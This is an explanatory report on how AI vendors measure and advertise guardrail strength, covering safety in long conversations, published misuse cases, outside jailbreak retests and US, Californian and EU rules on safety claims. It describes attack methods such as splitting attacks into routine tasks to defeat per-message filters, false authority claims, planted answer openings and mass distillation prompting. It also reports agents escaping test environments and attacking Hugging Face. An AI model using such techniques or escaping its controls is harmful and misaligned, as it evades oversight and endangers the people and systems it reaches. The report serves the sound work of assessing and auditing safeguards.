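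The score is oddly higher for the harder conversations, so the two figures probably come from different tests. It is also unclear whether the 95% refers to conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations contain no bad reply, one in 20 still contains at least one. If 95% of replies are safe and errors are independent, a conversation with 20 risky moments has only a 36% chance of avoiding any failure.

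OpenAI made a larger change in 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes in which a model records earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The company also trained ChatGPT to take more account of what came earlier in the same conversation. In internal tests on simulated high-risk conversations, the share of safe responses improved as follows:

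| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't give the rates before and after the change. If a 50% improvement means that safe responses became one and a half times as common, the rate might have gone from 60% to 90%, or from 30% to 45%. It can't have started above 67%, or it would have ended above 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%. On either reading, ChatGPT had been failing in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests. OpenAI picked especially challenging cases for the new tests, so this is consistent with the earlier 95%, but it shows how much such a figure depends on which conversations are tested.

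Safety summaries could also make ChatGPT too cautious with harmless users, especially if a summary is wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without them, which is reassuring but doesn't measure how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses harmless requests.

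### Misuse that vendors found themselves

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that got past misuse protections that the company calls "generally effective". In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

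The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked like routine technical work. Splitting an attack this way defeats filters that check one message at a time, and here the operators used it against real targets.

Refusal training failed to stop this attack. Monitoring eventually detected it, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic says the attack's persistence triggered the detection. At the peak, the group was sending several requests a second. Persistence can therefore help the defender as well as the attacker, since every extra request gives monitoring another chance to detect the attack.

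Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began work on earlier detection. Its report doesn't say when the campaign began or how many requests Claude refused, so readers can't calculate how long it took to catch the group or the group's success rate. Claude also made things up, such as stolen passwords that didn't work. That reduced the harm, but a vendor can't count a model's unreliability as a guardrail, because the next model may be more reliable.

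By September 2026, this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding the software's purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found the activity in an internal investigation and banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools it could keep using without Claude.

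In another, larger-scale case, an AI company running a distillation campaign tried to obtain Claude's private reasoning, which Claude normally doesn't show in full. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and Claude's guardrails rejected the "vast majority". The company then ran a much larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. If the guardrails had rejected 99% of the requests (a hypothetical figure), the company would still have found about 120 working techniques. A low average success rate offers little protection when an attacker can identify the successful attempts and repeat them.

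Account bans also look weaker in practice than in theory. In the earlier example, where each failure risks a ban, an attacker with 50 accounts would have about a 99% chance of success. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly switched to a second when the first was gone. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

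There is also some evidence of guardrails working. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, though this could partly be because they were on sale for only part of the period. More convincingly, Anthropic saw staff at the Chinese company Zhipu give up on extracting Fable's cyber skills and switch to Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

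According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, operators also manipulated the company's models into reproducing their protected reasoning in a form users could see, without breaking its encryption or reaching stored conversations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, dates the earliest activity to July 1, 2026. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. By July 28, when it says it fully stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

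Those 16,000 prompts average only four per user, so a rule that bans an account after, say, 20 suspicious prompts would have missed the campaign. Only a system that compares accounts could have recognized it. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its signup controls, expanded its monitoring and fixed the bug that had let users carry protected data from one conversation into another. It linked a core part of the activity to people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but published no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability in August, so the weakness was not especially hard to find.

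OpenAI's next threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, followed on October 8 and covers a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research organization in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns. Much of the fake organization's published research came from local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. A model can't easily refuse to help with propaganda when each request looks like ordinary office work.

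Vendors sometimes report refusals too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, so the refusal covered only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models for different steps. A vendor can therefore record a successful refusal while the attacker gets the same help from a competitor.

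### Outside retests of released models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results show how misleading a simple refusal test can be. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, the May 2026 evaluation in which an old public jailbreak still worked, began with direct requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused them all, so a tester who stopped there could truthfully have reported a 100% refusal rate. FAR.AI then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official programming interface, all simple enough for someone without machine-learning expertise.

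| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | Also the developer's standing instructions |
| Planted opening to the model's answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Also the start of the answer |

The old jailbreak took the least work and needs the least access, but it produced the best result. *Security Stress Test* reports that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so there was almost no jailbreak tax. The evaluation doesn't state how many requests FAR.AI used or how it graded the answers. Those details would matter a great deal if the success rate were 5%, but it was 98–100% in every domain, so only very bad grading could change the conclusion.

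FAR.AI's write-up includes no response from DeepSeek. A vendor that releases a model's weights can't patch the downloaded copies later, so before release it should at least test the new model against every well-known jailbreak for the previous version.

The same jailbreak can also give very different results on different models. In 2026, a researcher working in a personal capacity tried one universal jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies. It combined techniques that others had published, and the researcher didn't adapt it to individual models. Each model received 179 harmful requests, both directly and inside the jailbreak. Where possible, the researcher ran the test once with the model's reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it set high. A response counted as a success only if an automated judge gave it the maximum score.

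Newer models mostly did better. The jailbreak worked every time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. It worked almost every time on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but not on the company's newer Muse Spark 1.1, where filters blocked many of the requests before the model answered. The researcher had begun reporting the jailbreak to companies in September 2025, so some of the improvement may come from patches for this attack.

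Resistance can also fall from one version to the next, as it did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet in Rahman and colleagues' test. A buyer can't assume that an upgrade will be as resistant as the model it replaces.

The reasoning setting mattered as much as the version for some models. On Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the jailbreak succeeded 99.4% of the time with reasoning off and 23.5% with it on. For the newer Kimi K3, the rates were about 20% and zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead used the extra reasoning to give more detailed harmful answers. An attacker will choose the weakest setting, so a vendor's claim should cover every setting that customers can select. If Moonshot reported only Kimi K3's result with reasoning on, the figure would be accurate but would leave out the roughly 20% success rate with reasoning off.

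### The missing denominators

All these cases come from people who caught or caused a failure and decided to publish it. Anthropic says openly that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. The number of published cases depends on at least four things:

> published cases = attempts × success rate × share detected × share published

Two invented vendors show why the count alone means little.

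| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at misuse | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful attempts | 100 (1%) | 200 (20%) |
| Successes the vendor detected | 50 | 20 |
| Cases it published | 10 | 10 |
| Successes it never noticed | 50 | 180 |

Both vendors publish ten cases, although attacks succeed 20 times as often against Vendor B. If B doubled its detection rate and still published half of what it found, it would publish 20 cases and look worse, even though its customers would be safer. A vendor that never looked for misuse would have no cases to report.

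Publicity also biases the published evidence. A 100% success rate against a well-known model attracts more attention than failed attacks, so outside testers have less reason to write up the failures. Vendors have the opposite incentive and prefer to publish cases in which they banned the user. Neither group's reports are a fair sample of what happens when people try to misuse a product.

Counts of banned accounts leave out people who weren't caught. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This is a much broader sample than a few dramatic cases, but it can't show how many other people tried and gave up, or succeeded unnoticed.

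The vendor could estimate how many abusive accounts it missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations. That total is real, but the breakdown in this example is hypothetical. Suppose the automated systems had found 600 of the accounts and the investigators 400, including 168 that the automated systems also found. The automated systems would then have caught 42% of the accounts that the investigators found. If they caught the same share of all abusive accounts, there would be about 1,430 in total, and Anthropic would have missed roughly 600. The estimate assumes that the two methods work independently, but investigators often start from automated flags, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missed accounts too low.

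Reading a random sample of conversations works less well, because serious misuse is rare. If one conversation in 100,000 involved it, staff who read 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of finding none. Planting known cases is a better check. A red team could run 200 realistic misuse projects through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and count how many the company caught and how long it took.

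Vendors could publish the following figures at regular intervals:

- The number of suspected misuse attempts for each type of harm, the share that the guardrails blocked, and how the vendor decides what counts as an attempt.
- The number of confirmed successes, including those it doesn't describe in detail, and how it chose the ones it does.
- How each success came to light: an automated flag, an investigation, a tip from outside or harm to a victim.
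- The typical time, and number of harmful answers, between an account's first misuse and its ban.
- The share of planted cases that the monitors caught.
- For conversations with people in distress, the rate of safe responses after 10, 100 and 500 messages, before and after each change.
- The results of the same set of old jailbreaks on every new version and at every setting, alongside results for new attacks.

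The number of attempts will always be uncertain. Some people who seem to be attacking are students, researchers or novelists, and an attacker who splits the work well enough may never be counted. The vendor should therefore keep its definition of an attempt the same from one period to the next, or publish counts under both the old and new definitions when it changes. Publishing detailed detection rates could also show attackers where monitoring is weakest. A vendor could reduce that risk by grouping similar harms and delaying publication by a few months, while giving the full figures to a government institute or an outside auditor.

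## What the law requires a vendor to show

Vendors can mostly decide whether to publish figures like these, but in the United States, a company needs evidence for what it claims in its advertising. California and the European Union also expect developers of the most capable models to document how they manage severe risks. Lawmakers didn't design any of these rules for claims about persistent manipulation, and officials see much more of the evidence than the public does.

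### Evidence before the claim

The broadest US rule comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1984), an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before making it. A company without one breaks the law even if later evidence proves the claim true, though that evidence can persuade the FTC not to sue. A vendor therefore can't claim at launch that its guardrails hold and rely on a bounty that closes three months later to prove it.

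The FTC weighs six factors to decide how much evidence is reasonable: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and the amount that experts consider reasonable. A claim about blocking help with biological weapons would need far more testing than a claim that a homework assistant avoids swearing. If an advertisement mentions specific support, such as "tests prove", the company must have at least that level of support. A vendor that advertises "rigorous external testing" therefore needs outside tests that were in fact rigorous. A seal of approval from an industry body doesn't automatically protect the company.

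The rule covers implied claims as well as express ones, if customers could reasonably read the advertisement that way. Vague praise is harder to challenge because it may not assert anything objective. The rule would cover "blocks 99% of attacks" but might not cover "strong safeguards." "Resists persistent manipulation" falls between the two, but a customer could reasonably take it to mean that someone tested the product against people who kept trying to get past its guardrails.

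If a vendor tries 1,000 harmful prompts once each and none work, the test supports a claim about single attempts but is weak evidence that the guardrails resist persistent manipulation.

### The IntelliVision case

In December 2024 the FTC applied this rule to a claim much like "our guardrails can't be broken". IntelliVision, a California company that sold face-recognition software for home security systems, said on its website that its anti-spoofing technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC alleged that the company's testing was insufficient to support that "unqualified claim".

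The FTC's complaint against IntelliVision doesn't allege that anyone had fooled the company's system. For a guardrail claim, the FTC likewise wouldn't have to find a jailbreak, only to show that the vendor's tests were too weak to support the claim as worded. The FTC also cited IntelliVision's presentations to trade customers, so a vendor can't assume that the rule protects only consumers.

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported this part of the case "without reservation", according to the Federal Register (2024), and called the anti-spoofing statement a "categorical claim". He also discussed the claim that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", and argued that a company that leaves a word undefined must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that advertises "resistance" without stating the harms, the attackers or the number of tries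 might have to support every reasonable reading of that word.

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The order bars the company from claiming its software detects spoofing unless the company has "competent and reliable testing". Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The order sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum error rate.

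The company must also document its methods and results, and keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. If a chatbot vendor under a similar order hired five red teams and four found universal jailbreaks, it would have to keep all five reports. It would have to show them to the FTC on request, but wouldn't have to show them to anyone else.

The order required no payment, although the FTC put the maximum penalty for each later violation at $51,744. It binds only IntelliVision and its successors, so for other AI companies it is only a guide to the FTC's thinking. Courts may also accept evidence that the FTC rejects. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against the agency over the testing behind a building material's insulation claims. Gordon (2021), in *FTC Put to the Test on Inadequate Testing Claims*, takes the ruling as a sign that courts are often more flexible than the FTC about what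 counts as a reasonable basis.

IntelliVision also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The US standards agency NIST publishes comparative tests of face-recognition software, so the FTC could check that claim. On one measure, IntelliVision's algorithms weren't among the top 100. The FTC couldn't check a similar claim about guardrails this way, because no government agency publishes a ranking of named chatbots by how well they resist jailbreaks.

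### Investigations of AI safety claims

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Under a 1984 policy, the agency requests evidence for advertising claims privately and rarely publicizes such inquiries before they end. An outsider who suspects that a vendor's claim has no basis can complain to the FTC but has no right to see what the vendor submits in response.

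In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public when it described its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure. The court hasn't ruled on these allegations.

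The lawsuit is about safeguards during OpenAI's own research, and California accepts in its complaint that the company adds protections to the models it releases. The case therefore doesn't test a claim that a product resists jailbreaks, but it does show that a state can treat statements about AI safety as a business practice and sue over them under ordinary consumer law. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court found 1,000 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $5 million, a small sum for OpenAI.

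The case also shows that an investigator can learn things a vendor hasn't made public, though doing so can be hard. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it told the attorney general's office that there had been more than 80, a figure the public learned from the complaint. The state says OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If an attorney general with subpoena power struggles to get full records, an ordinary customer is unlikely to get them.

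### California's SB 53

California also has a law specifically for advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report with the results of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card containing this information can serve as the report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

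The law doesn't require a company to hire outside evaluators. A company that does hire them can disclose their involvement without revealing much about how thoroughly they tested, as OpenAI's account of the private tests of GPT-5.6 shows. Companies may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Some redactions are necessary, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has removed a dangerous prompt or an embarrassing success rate.

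The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban. A vendor that falsely said nobody had found a universal biology jailbreak could violate it. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, so most claims about scams, self-harm or leaked customer records would fall outside the ban.

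Lawmakers also weakened the ban before passing it by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The exemption protects a company that relied on a careful test that later proved wrong. It could also protect one that sincerely trusted a weak test, if a court found that trust reasonable. Without an exemption, though, companies would have a stronger reason to say as little as possible about their guardrails.

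California's SB 53 did not cover one major incident, the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The title of the state's complaint cites unfair-competition and nuisance law instead. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares these laws with California's.

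### The European code

The European Union comes closest to requiring evidence about jailbreaks. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of severe, large-scale harm. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how companies can meet those duties. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for safety measures robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, but doesn't define "enough" as a success rate or a number of attempts.

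Companies that sign this chapter also agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

The first exception saves duplicate work, but the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, and two models with similar abilities can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation. A company using this exception should show that the new model's guardrails are as strong as the old one's. The second exception may matter more, because few organizations have the skill and security clearance to test weapons-related guardrails.

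Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and the measures taken against them, according to the law firm BCLP. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A buyer might therefore see one sentence about a red-team exercise when the regulator has the full record.

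A company can refuse to sign the code and show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers include demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. If it doubted a company's claim that its guardrails resist persistent manipulation, the Commission could therefore test the product itself, which would be more useful than reading the company's summary.

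### The June 2026 executive order

Federal testing of AI models before release remains voluntary in the US. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

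The government already had voluntary testing agreements with major developers through CAISI (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order added a formal review window and a larger role for the security agencies. It doesn't mention guardrails or jailbreaks, and its benchmark measures what a model can do, so a model could qualify as "covered" however well its guardrails work. The results are classified, although agencies can share assessments with developers and researchers.

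The order also states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later the government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5, so a company's voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that officials won't use other powers.

### How far the rules reach

| Rule | Who can enforce it | What it requires | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US advertising law | The FTC | A reasonable basis before the claim | Usually nothing, unless the FTC brings a case |
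| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A published framework and risk results, and no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | The framework and results, with redactions |
| EU AI Act, with the code as one way to comply | The European Commission | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | At most a summary |
| June 2026 order | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Nothing from developers | Nothing, unless someone chooses to publish |

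US advertising law applies most broadly to a general claim that a chatbot "resists persistent manipulation" because it isn't limited to catastrophes. SB 53 and the European code provide more documents, but only about severe risks and only from developers of very capable models. A company that builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model would probably face only the advertising rule and similar state laws.

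None of these rules sets an attempt budget, so a vendor can test each request once, ten times or 10,000 times, as long as the evidence is adequate for the vendor's claims. European officials considered more specific targets, but the European Commission (2025) left key performance indicators out of the code's third draft and told companies not to expect any in the final version.

### The case against fixed numbers

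If regulators filled this gap with a pass mark, they would also have to specify the judge used to score responses and a procedure for human review. A law could require, for example, that no more than 5% of harmful requests succeed within 100 attempts. Even a perfectly safe product could fail that test if the judge were imperfect, because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm.

Lawmakers would also have to specify the test requests and the attackers, since a weak product can pass if the requests are easy. Once these were specified, vendors would have a strong incentive to block those particular attacks. The law would need to limit false refusals as well, and a limit that suits a children's tutor would not suit a tool used by security researchers.

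A fixed number of attempts in a legal standard would soon be outdated. Better automation could make 100 attempts trivial, while stronger account monitoring could make even 20 hard to reach. Changing a legal standard takes much longer than changing an attack program, and companies might stop improving once they had met the old number. A single limit would also apply equally to a bypass that reveals public information and one that helps build a weapon.

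In the IntelliVision case, Commissioner Ferguson declined to choose one statistical definition of "bias" because people reasonably disagree about what the word means, but he still held the company responsible for the meaning its customers might take from it. Regulators could treat "resistance" the same way and let vendors choose their measure, provided the vendors state it and have evidence for it.

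If vendors choose the measure, they will tend to choose one that makes their product look good, and buyers won't be able to compare products. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard avoids this by giving every model the same test. It would work better as a condition of government purchases than as a law, because contracts are easier to revise than laws.

The objections are much weaker for fixed reporting rules. A law could require vendors to publish attack success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts, along with the judge's error rates and the false-refusal rate, without setting a maximum for any of them. Vendors might still prepare for those numbers of attempts. But a vendor with a poor result could keep selling its product while it fixed the problem, so it would have less reason to game the test than if failing kept the product off the market.
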